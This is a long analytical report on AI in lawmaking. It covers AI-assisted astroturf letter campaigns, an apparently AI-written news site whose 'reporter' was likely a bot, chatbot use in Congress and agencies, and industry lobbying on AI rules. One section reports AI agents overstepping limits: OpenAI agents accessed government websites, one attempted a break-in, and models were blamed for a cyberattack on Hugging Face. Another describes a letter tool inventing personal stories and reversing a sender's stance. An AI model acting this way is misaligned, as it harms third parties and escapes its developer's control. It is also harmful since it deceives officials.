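Air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area also received emails against proposed pollution rules. A business-backed group called the Common Sense Coalition had used Speak4, another company that advertises AI tools. At least ten people named as senders had not agreed to the emails, according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* investigation cited by the Sierra Club. A *Los Angeles Times* commentary then stated that the coalition had used AI, which the newspaper later corrected. According to Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*, the coalition says its campaign did not use AI. For both Speak4 and CiviClick, the company's marketing is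 poor evidence of how a particular client wrote its letters.

A similar campaign in North Carolina seems to have damaged its own cause. In summer 2025, Forsyth County's seven commissioners received hundreds of nearly identical emails supporting a gas pipeline expansion, including one from "sexdemon@mocospace.com". Two commissioners wrote back to the supposed senders, who said they had sent nothing, according to E&E News' *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*. Takemura reports that CiviClick was also involved in producing these emails.

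Dan Besse, one of the commissioners, found the replies strange because "nobody ever responded saying, 'Thanks for responding to my message.'" A critic quoted in Carolina Political Review's *A fossil fuel company attempted to fake a grassroots movement* (2025) thought the pipeline company had hurt its own cause. The emails were easy to recognise as a campaign because they were so similar, which also suggests that AI had done little or nothing to vary them. Better-written letters might have caused less suspicion, although commissioners would still have exposed the campaign by replying to them.

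### AI-drafted letters about the Paramount merger

AI's role is much clearer in a campaign over Paramount's attempt to buy Warner Bros. Discovery. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 11 other state attorneys general had sued to block the deal. In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities began texting Californians, warning that Paramount might leave the state and take thousands of jobs with it unless Bonta settled. The group's website offered to help people write to Bonta and suggested they describe a time when they or someone close to them had lost a job.

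In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, Antell (2026), an opponent of the merger, describes giving the software a single sentence that thanked Bonta for working to stop the deal. The software produced a letter in Antell's name that urged Bonta to drop the case and recalled a painful search for work, which Antell had never mentioned.

This single test, by someone who wanted the campaign to fail, does not show how often the software reversed people's views. The software may have been built for supporters and handled an opponent badly. The invented memory is harder to excuse, because a supporter's letter could contain one too, and Bonta's staff might read it as a true account of hardship.

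Tanner Kelly co-founded the group and also founded Influent, which supplies the software. He calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the tool helps people tell their real stories. Senders can review a letter before it goes out. Kelly says the campaign is independent of Paramount but would not say who pays for it. According to Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026), the group denies that Paramount has "directly funded" it, a wording that does not rule out indirect funding. Warner Bros. Discovery has denied paying for the texts, and Paramount had not commented when Antell wrote.

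The letters had not changed Bonta's position by early September, when the states were still preparing for a trial in March 2027. A judge will decide the case on antitrust law, so the letters could help Paramount only by persuading Bonta, an elected official, to settle before the trial.

Simple identity checks would not catch this problem. The Southern California agency could ask people whether they had sent an email, but someone who had used the Influent tool and pressed "send" would truthfully say yes, even if they had skimmed the letter and missed the invented story. An official would also need to ask whether the letter was accurate.

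### A news site with AI-written articles about AI policy

Unlike those campaigns, The Wire by Acutus dealt at least partly with AI regulation. This anonymous website launched in December 2025 and published 94 articles in less than four months, on subjects including drug prices, Senate races and AI policy. It offered the articles free to other publishers and described them as independent reporting.

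In April 2026, a supposed Acutus reporter called Michael Chen asked to interview Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy advocacy group Encode, about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen offered only written questions. Calvin passed the request to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) describes what followed.

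Johnston ran every article through Pangram, a tool that detects AI writing. It classed 69% as fully AI-written and 28% as partly AI-written, leaving only three that appeared to be entirely human work. Detection tools can make mistakes, but Johnston also looked at the code the website sent to every visitor's browser. The code included a button for generating a story draft, a box for background information "for the AI to use", and suggested questions for an "AI interviewer".

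People seem to have done very little editing. According to the site's record of its automated reviews, an operator typically took 44 seconds to work through all the problems the software had found in an article. The software had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but the operator published them anyway.

At least one real expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, appears to have been deceived. Fuller wrote on LinkedIn about sharing views with Acutus, which Fuller believed was the work of independent journalists.

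#### Who was behind it

Johnston's evidence about who ran and paid for the site is more circumstantial. It links the site through two firms to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, Leading the Future has $125 million and opposes AI regulation by the states. Its main backers are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

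| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the articles | Pangram's results and the site's own code | Strong |
| "Michael Chen" was an AI system | The code for an AI interviewer, Pangram's result for the email, and no trace of a reporter with that name at Acutus | Strong, though nobody has confirmed it |
| Novus Public Affairs, a PR firm, ran the site | Its president shared the articles and appeared in one as a source; several articles suited Novus's clients | Moderate |
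| Leading the Future paid for the AI articles | Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and that firm's chief executive co-founded the super PAC; the articles used similar arguments | Weak |

The last claim rests on the assumptions that Novus ran the site, that Targeted Victory paid for the AI articles, and that the money came from the super PAC and not from another of Targeted Victory's clients. Johnston cautiously wrote that the super PAC "appears to be" funding Acutus.

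About 15% of the articles concerned AI. Others suited the interests of drug companies, the cryptocurrency industry, property groups and Republican Senate candidates. This mix supports the idea that a PR firm ran the site for various clients, but makes it less likely that the site existed mainly to serve the super PAC. Johnston also has a stake in the dispute, having accused the same political network of running an anonymous account that attacked Johnston personally.

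Leading the Future and OpenAI distanced themselves from Acutus after the story appeared, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*. Nobody has published a payment record or contract that would settle the matter. OpenAI prohibits customers from using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, but nobody has established which company's model Acutus used.

#### Whether the site had any influence

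Acutus had almost no readers, and Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it. One article attacked the companies that manage US drug benefits, ten days before President Trump signed a law to reform them. The drug industry's main trade group had wanted this law and spent $38 million on lobbying in 2025. Given that lobbying and the site's small readership, the article is very unlikely to have made a difference. There is also no evidence that the site affected the Tennessee bill.

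The operators of Acutus may have intended the site for language models rather than human readers. They gave several AI companies' software broad permission to read its pages and included a file written specially for language models. An official who asked a chatbot about a bill might therefore receive an answer based on an Acutus article without visiting the site, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

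Acutus may have been more effective at pressuring individual critics. After John Sherman, who campaigns on AI safety, made a controversial remark about data centres, the site named clients of his video company and reported that it had asked each of them whether they would keep working with the firm. A few such messages could discourage someone from speaking in public, even if nobody read the article.

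### OpenAI's agents on US government websites

In all these campaigns, people decided what the messages should achieve. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had interacted with several US government websites in ways the company had not expected. It was reviewing cases in which its models had behaved in undesired ways while using the internet during training and testing.

MPR News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents read public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and accessed data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that they had used SEC passwords, seen private information or changed anything in the SEC's systems. Most of the activity it had reviewed came from ordinary research tasks, in which an agent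 looked for reliable information to answer a question.

Transluce, an independent AI research lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The department found no evidence of an effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found unwanted activity on sites belonging to the Justice and Commerce Departments and to five states, but it could not clearly trace all of this to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

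CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) carried the same Associated Press story under a headline about agents "going rogue". The phrase fairly describes an attempted break-in, but it is misleading for an agent that looks up census figures.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the agents wanted to affect regulation, and none of the reports describes an agent writing comments to an agency, contacting officials or trying to change a draft rule. The SEC and the Census Bureau publish a great deal of data that an agent might need for a research question, and neither has a leading role in regulating AI. The Department of Education's civil rights office would also be an unlikely target for an agent trying to weaken AI rules.

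A website's records can show what an agent did but not always why. To rule out a political aim more firmly, investigators would need to see the task each agent was given and the reasoning it produced. OpenAI is the most likely source of this information, so outsiders largely depend on the company's cooperation or a legal order.

The incidents are still relevant to the vulnerability argument because they show that agents can take actions their developer did not want, including against a public body, and that the developer may learn about some of them from outsiders. In cases published only a month earlier, Schmitz and colleagues had found little sign of autonomous use of government websites. An agent that can misuse a public website to finish a research task might do the same to finish a lobbying task that a person had given it, even if it had no political aim of its own.

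So far, however, incidents like these have brought OpenAI more attention from regulators. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its most capable models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California responded by opening a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

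### Which cases come to light

All of these cases are public because someone noticed something, and often because the people responsible were careless or wanted attention.

| Case | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Net neutrality | A state investigation obtained internal documents |
| Southern California | The organisers advertised their success, and journalists reviewed public records |
| Bay Area | Journalists checked with people named as senders |
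| North Carolina | Commissioners replied to suspicious emails |
| Paramount merger | An opponent tested the letter-writing tool |
| Acutus | An experienced campaigner doubted an interview request, and the site's code was open to anyone |
| OpenAI's agents | The company reviewed its own models, and an outside lab investigated separately |

A more careful organiser could have avoided most of these mistakes, so the known campaigns may not be typical. As an invented example, suppose half of all clumsy campaigns come to light, but only one careful campaign in 50 does. If the public knew of nine clumsy campaigns and one careful one, the real totals would be about 18 clumsy and 50 careful.

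The bias can also make such campaigns look more successful than they are. People who lose a vote have a reason to investigate the winners, as supporters of the Southern California rules did. If the board had adopted the rules, far fewer people would have asked where the 20,000 emails came from. Consultants are also more likely to advertise campaigns that won.

Three of the cases concern gas or air pollution. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that such emails, often produced with automation and AI, have become common in disputes over energy projects and environmental rules. Energy companies may use these methods more than others do, but their campaigns may also be more likely to be noticed. The Sierra Club has pressed for investigations in California and drawn reporters' attention to the North Carolina emails, and few other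 policy areas have a national organisation looking so hard for fake letters. Similar campaigns about AI bills might go unnoticed because fewer people are checking.

Agencies could get a better estimate by contacting a random sample of commenters on many rules, including rules where nobody suspects a problem. This would take a lot of work, because at the 3% reply rate the Southern California agency got, an agency would have to contact nearly 14,000 people to hear from 400.

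## How legislators and regulators use AI themselves

AI can also shape a law when nobody is running a campaign. A legislator's aide might ask a chatbot to summarise a bill on AI, or an agency lawyer might ask one to draft a proposed rule. Both then work from text written by an AI company's product. If that product favours its developer's interests, even by accident, the bias enters their working papers.

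Legislators and regulators can use AI made by companies that their decisions affect. House staff may use Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. The company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects that included AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The US Department of Transportation has planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and Google's parent company also controls Waymo, whose driverless cars the department regulates. These are conflicts of interest, but they do not show that Claude or Gemini gives slanted answers.

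### Chatbots in Congress

In summer 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. An aide had pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record, so the first line of the amendment's summary was garbled and included the words "Claude responded". Luna was unembarrassed and said most staff use such tools. The aide had broken no House rule, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026).

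Both chambers of Congress allow staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. Aides told the Post that they used chatbots to draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings. One subcommittee had asked AI to suggest witnesses. The choice of witnesses may matter more than the drafting, because members mostly hear the arguments of the people they invite. If a model tended to suggest large companies and their trade associations, smaller critics could be left out of hearings.

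House guidance bars staff from giving a chatbot constituents' personal information and from using one to make deepfakes, decide personnel matters or finalise legislation. A policy from September 2024 also required a manager's approval for uses such as drafting a member's talking points, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. But most of the staff The Washington Post interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name anyone either chamber had punished for breaking them. Some offices have stricter rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may not use AI to produce final speeches, and her office makes unannounced checks.

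An advocate quoted by Roll Call (2026) in April described Congress's uptake of AI as "a slow adoption". In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices still could not use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety. This limits how far those tools can influence senators' work, but it also makes senators rely more on what developers and critics tell them about the systems they may regulate.

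### What the spending records show

POPVOX, a civic technology company, searched the House's published accounts for AI products and found $156,693 of spending between January 2025 and March 2026. About $126,000 of that went to chatbots, with $112,442 spent on ChatGPT and $13,396 on Claude. Some of the rest went to software that transcribes meetings or edits recordings. Spending on all these products was 3.5 times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2025.

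Members' own offices spent only $102,953 over 15 months. That is less than $240 per representative, enough for about a year of one $20-a-month subscription. The same accounts show about $6.2 million going to Microsoft and to broader data and legislative-tracking services.

However, the spending records are a poor measure of AI use. They don't show the use of free accounts, and no entry names Copilot, although the House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and roughly half are now in use. The Senate's records show no chatbot spending, yet FedScoop reported that the Senate decided in March 2026 to offer every employee a free licence for either ChatGPT or Gemini. The recorded spending suggests that use is growing, but most use probably doesn't appear in it.

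### Bills that take longer to repair than to write

House staff are not allowed to let a chatbot finalise a bill, so much of the checking falls to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Politico investigation based on interviews with eight current and former officials. One person who had advised the office on technology said its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to draft it themselves.

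That is one anonymous adviser's judgement, and nobody has published timings that would confirm it. The office received 72% more requests for legislation in 2025 than in 2023, according to Gizmodo, but that figure covers all requests, whether or not AI was involved. The office was already busy before chatbots were common in Congress. In 2023 and 2024 it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It has hired many lawyers since, so its average lawyer now has 22% less experience than in 2019 and 2020, which may also slow the work.

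The adviser's claim is still plausible. A lawyer drafting from scratch can ask what the member wants, but one who receives a fluent draft has to work out which choices the member made and which the model made, and check every cross-reference. If an AI safety bill defines "developer" in a way that leaves out companies that adapt someone else's model, the definition might be a compromise, an AI drafting mistake or a clause that a lobbyist wanted. The lawyers can query it, but the member has to decide who the law should cover.

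One staffer told Politico that outside groups were also using Claude or ChatGPT to write legislative language. Lobbyists have always supplied draft bills, but groups that could never afford a legislative lawyer can now supply them too. When these drafts reach the drafting office, they cause the same strain that agencies face when submissions become longer and more complex.

### Agencies that draft rules and sort comments with AI

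Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The count covers all kinds of government work, so it is a poor measure of how many rules AI has helped to write.

The best-documented case is the Department of Transportation. In December 2025, more than 100 of its employees watched a demonstration in which Gemini drafted a proposed rule from a few keywords. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. But one employee recalled that the draft seemed to lack the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. In January 2026, ProPublica revealed the department's plan to use AI to write regulations and reported that the department had already used it to draft an aviation rule that had not yet been published.

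The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. "We want good enough," he told colleagues, according to meeting notes. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to catch mistakes. Two administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading the way, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

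Other agencies use AI after they have published a proposal. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a tool that classifies each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral about a rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. It also reports former officials' warnings that courts might overturn rules made with such tools.

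A court can address problems with an agency's use of AI only if someone sues. The law professor Bridget Dooling argues that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings and that AI-written text can pass undetected, so people who might sue do not know which rules to challenge (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Guidance from the National Archives may make this use even harder to discover, because it exempts AI used for "personal convenience" from record-keeping rules (Will, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, 2026). If an official's questions to a chatbot fell under this exemption, a judge might never see them.

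Experts disagree about whether agencies should use AI in rulemaking. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, would treat a language model like a junior employee whose work always needs review. Ascher's test is whether checking an answer takes less effort than producing it. A lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but not whether it fits every relevant decision. Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* sets out the position of the consumer group Public Citizen, which opposes using AI at any stage of rulemaking. Skerry argues that people checking an AI-built record would also have to find what the model had left out, which would probably take longer than building the record themselves.

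Skerry's objection is strong when AI assembles evidence or summarises thousands of comments, because omissions are hard to spot. It is much weaker when AI tidies a paragraph an expert wrote, because the expert can compare the two versions. Ascher's test allows for this difference and would rule out most of what the Transportation Department's presenter proposed.

### Traces of AI in government documents

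Agencies rarely disclose how they use AI, so researchers have looked for signs of it in what governments publish. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) examines 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese sources. It compares documents from 2024 to April 2026 with a baseline from 2021, before ChatGPT.

The study used Pangram, the detector Johnston had run on the Acutus articles. Pangram splits a document into passages, classifies each one and gives the share of the text that looks AI-written, from 0 to 1. All ten sources scored close to zero in 2021. By 2026 the average was 0.05 for the US sources and 0.07 for the Chinese ones. The 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the study does not show that Chinese officials use AI more.

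| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average share flagged as AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | 100 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| China's science ministry | 42 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
| News from DARPA, the US defence research agency | 13 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |
| US Federal Register documents that mention AI | 86 | No signal | – |
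| White House science office releases | 5 | No signal | – |

An average of 0.05 could mean that AI wrote all of one document in 20 or a twentieth of every document.

The internet regulator is the most relevant source for AI policy because it writes many of China's rules for generative AI. Its near-zero score in 2021 makes it unlikely that Pangram mistakes Chinese official prose for AI-written text, but independent tests of Pangram on Chinese text are scarce. The scores also don't show which model the regulator's staff may have used. It could be a product of a company they regulate or one the government runs.

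The White House result means very little because it is based on only five documents. Even if the detector flagged none of them, AI could have helped to write up to about 45% of the office's releases. For the 86 Federal Register documents, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 3%, if they are a fair sample. The Federal Register result is reasonable evidence that by April 2026 US agencies were publishing little unedited AI text in documents about AI.

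People can evade AI detectors by rewording the text, and detectors cannot tell whether a model supplied a document's content or only polished its wording. An official who asks a chatbot which objections matter and then writes up the answer leaves no trace in the wording. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend using the scores to decide where to look more closely, not to accuse the writers of particular documents. Grants from Pangram helped pay for the study.

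### Whether models agree about what the public said

Researchers can test how well models do an official's work even when they cannot tell whether the official used one. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave 1,260 public comments on a 2016 proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept federal food benefits to four models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. For each comment, a model had to state whether the writer supported the rule and give the main argument in one or two words.

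All four models were good at identifying the writer's position, matching people's labels on a set of 150 comments between 93% and 96% of the time on average. They differed much more in how they described the arguments. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each found about 235 different themes, while Llama found 162 and Mistral found 137.

Najera and colleagues measured how far two lists of themes overlapped by dividing the number of labels on both lists by the number of different labels across the two. If two models each produced 200 labels and had 12 in common, the overlap would be 12 / 388, or 0.03. The average overlap was 0.03 for two different models and 0.13 for one model given differently worded instructions. This measure exaggerates the disagreement because it counts "cost" and "expense" as different labels. Still, the choice of model changed the themes found in the comments more than the wording of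 the instructions did.

An agency can make the models' labels more consistent by giving them a fixed list of categories. When Najera and colleagues supplied 17 categories from earlier research by experts, the deepest disagreements disappeared. They argue that the list hid the disagreements without settling them, since a comment that makes three arguments still ends up in one category. In a follow-up with 40 comments, a person who had seen all the models' labels often changed an answer to something no model had suggested. Another reader might have chosen differently, but the result suggests that four models together can miss a reading that a human finds.

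The models were therefore most reliable at sorting comments by whether they support a rule, which is what the CDC's tool does. But that task matters least in US law, where the arguments in the comments matter more, and the models identified different arguments. An agency that used only Mistral would have started with a shorter list of themes than one that used GPT-5.4, though a longer list may just split the same concern into smaller pieces.

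Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having staff read the comments on which the models disagree. That would save a lot of reading, but staff would still miss an argument that every model overlooked. Ascher points out that agencies could also compare a model's summary with the comments that staff independently judged significant. If neither check is practical, Ascher suggests that the agency consider not using the model.

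### Whether models favour their developers

Researchers have measured some biases that could affect an official's work. For example, Spangher and colleagues found mildness and a lean towards government commenters in some models. House officials know about one bias in Copilot because it refuses to write anything that criticises a politician or party.

These studies did not measure whether a model favours the company that built it, though such a bias is possible. Spangher and colleagues compared types of commenter, and Najera and colleagues used comments about groceries. A model that makes the public sound milder could help AI companies by softening objections to them, but it would help a pipeline company in the same way.

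A fairly simple experiment could measure whether AI models favour the companies that made them. Researchers could give models a summary task about an AI bill that would mainly cost one company money, changing only the company's name between trials. If, for example, Claude rated the company's objections as strong in 60% of trials when the company was Anthropic and 45% when it was Google, while Gemini showed the reverse pattern, favouritism would be the most likely explanation. If both models rated the objections as strong whichever company was named, they might share a lean against AI regulation, or the objections might be good. To tell which, researchers would need ratings from independent experts and a similar bill about another industry.

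A model could lean this way without its developer intending it. Ascher notes that the way people have written about a policy problem can shape what a model writes about it, so if companies published most of the detailed analysis in a debate, the model's writing could reflect their views. Customers can also put pressure on developers, as President Trump did in July 2025 when he tried to influence the political slant of the models that federal agencies buy by signing an order against "woke AI" in the government.

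Language models also tend to agree with their users, which limits how far a developer could use them to influence officials. A senator who distrusts AI companies and asks for arguments against them will probably get some. An aide who is new to the subject and asks an open question is easier to influence, because the aide has expressed no opinion for the model to agree with. The tendency to agree is also harmful in itself, since an official who wants to repeal a rule can easily get a fluent case for doing so.

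Even a small bias in an AI product could matter because so many offices use the same few. The biases of 435 representatives' aides may partly cancel out, but a bias in ChatGPT, which accounts for 72% of the AI spending that POPVOX identified, would push all its users in the same direction. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, saw a similar risk in laws with a learning algorithm built into them. Such laws could leave officials less room to make exceptions for an industry, but the risk of capture would return unless legislators could trust the algorithm's designers and its training data. Legislators need the same trust in a chatbot that only gives advice, although an official can ignore advice more easily than a formula written into law.

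### What understaffed offices gain

Any bias in a chatbot has to be compared with the bias in the sources officials would otherwise use. Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, or about 150,000 for each member, while committee staffs are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980, according to Noveck (2025). An aide with no time to research a subject may well rely on a lobbyist, who is paid to promote a client's position.

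Huge bills also often reach members only hours before a vote, as a Washington Examiner article on how AI helps offices cope noted. At 200 words a page, one person would need about 35 hours to read a 2,500-page defence bill. A model can search it in minutes for every clause about AI, which an aide can then read in the original. Lobbyists already had this advantage by early 2024, when a company was advertising software that would find the parts of such a bill that mattered to each client, according to the Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024).

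Senator Angus King used Claude during a hearing in April 2026 to look up wind and solar capacity before questioning the energy secretary. King told Bobic and Larreal (2026), in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, that it was very useful for data but that "you have to be careful with it" for analysis. The distinction is sensible because an aide can check a capacity figure against official statistics but has no such source for checking a judgement about which policy is better. The figure still needs checking because chatbot answers sometimes contain made-up facts, and in Congress they have included citations to bills that do not exist.

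Legislators with the fewest staff probably gain the most from AI. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for policy research, letters, speeches and writing legislation. This might make Hulse less dependent on bills written by interest groups, but there may be nobody else in the office to notice a mistake.

Congress could rely less on AI companies' own chatbots and still benefit from AI. In March 2026 the Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million to build a platform for developing and managing models for the researchers who brief members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). The library might still have to start with a company's model, but its staff could choose which documents the model searched, record its answers and switch suppliers if they found a bias.

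## Attempts to regulate AI since 2016 and the pressure for and against them

A slanted chatbot or a flood of comments supports the vulnerability argument only if it helps stop governments from making rules. Governments have tried to regulate AI for ten years, usually with much of the industry opposed, so their record is a test of the argument. It is a rough test, because bills can fail for many reasons, including their own flaws, and because AI was of little use to lobbyists until about 2023.

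### Early calls for rules

In 2016 the Obama White House asked the public about the future of AI. The resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, said most respondents thought broad rules on AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that stage. It recommended adapting existing rules for products such as cars and aircraft. That year the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still have sold uncertified systems but would have faced stricter liability for any harm.

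In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose liability rules for robots and to consider an agency for robotics and AI. That July, Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors that regulators should act on AI before a disaster, because afterwards might be too late. In December, senators introduced a bill that would only have set up an advisory committee, and Congress did not pass it.

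Companies hardly needed to lobby against these ideas. The AI systems of the time sorted photos and recommended videos, few voters were worried, and officials did not know what a general AI law should cover. The lack of rules in these years is therefore poor evidence that the industry was powerful.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft banned a few uses of AI, set strict requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most other uses unregulated. It contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other businesses build into their products. ChatGPT made the gap obvious, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of such models.

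Developers lobbied hard against those duties. Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 described attempts to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing power threshold for the strictest rules. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Another said that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry.

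In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and suggested codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral, and Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha. Their governments wanted European competitors to the American developers, so they might have taken this position even if neither company had lobbied.

The final text still kept binding duties, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The companies did win a partial exemption for open-source models.

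They have since had more success in delaying the rules. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began in August as planned. But in November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

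One of the Commission's reasons was that the technical standards companies need to comply with the law were not ready. Private bodies write these standards, and companies have the staff to take part. As early as 2024, one of the experts suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing this work. Doing so would weaken the law without changing its text, but nobody has shown that companies caused the delay, and the standards were difficult to write in any case.

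### Letters, hearings and forums in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. Neither happened. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models.

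Few industries have asked Congress to regulate them as openly as the AI industry did, but Wei and colleagues report that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. One former congressional staffer they interviewed thought some large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, so that compliance would cost them nothing and their competitors would have to adopt the same practices.

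Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that autumn. Microsoft had hired Schumer's top aide and was the only company with two representatives at the first forum. The forums led to a roadmap in May 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research. The roadmap left regulation to the Senate's committees, which did not produce a general AI law.

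President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests. A president can issue or revoke such an order without Congress, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Meta and other large technology companies supported it. Congress can therefore legislate on a specific harm from AI when victims are easy to identify and the industry does not object.

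### Which channels of influence experts considered important

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024, between the Senate forums and the roadmap. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in the US and Europe. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

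| Channel | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the US a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding university research |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to engineers and famous executives |
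| Donations and gifts | 4 | Paying for election campaigns |
| Information overload | 1 | Many industry comments on a federal guide to AI risk |

These figures count the interviews in which each channel came up, and don't measure how much it changed any law. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI, which may have made them more suspicious of such companies. Even so, most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

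None of the channels requires AI. Information overload is the closest to agentic flooding, and only one expert raised it. The top two channels depend on access, and companies had plenty of it. Industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, and one expert explained that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like "a snub".

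Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought legal barriers hardly matter when a new competitor already needs a billion dollars to train a model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes a central AI regulator, also notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. A strict rule could be a sign of capture in Stigler's example of licensing, but with AI, the absence of a rule is usually more suspicious. The framework adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could all try to influence an AI regulator because AI threatens their incomes, and some of them would want stricter rules.

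A newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), looked for capture in 2,664 written comments to agencies on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research about eight times as often. The opposite would be expected if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material.

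Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control over what regulators know. But citations are an imperfect measure of information, because a company that supplies its own cost figures does not need to cite anyone. The study also did not measure whether any comment changed a decision. The companies may have put their effort into lobbying, the media and congressional hearings instead, where the researchers note that industry has a large advantage.

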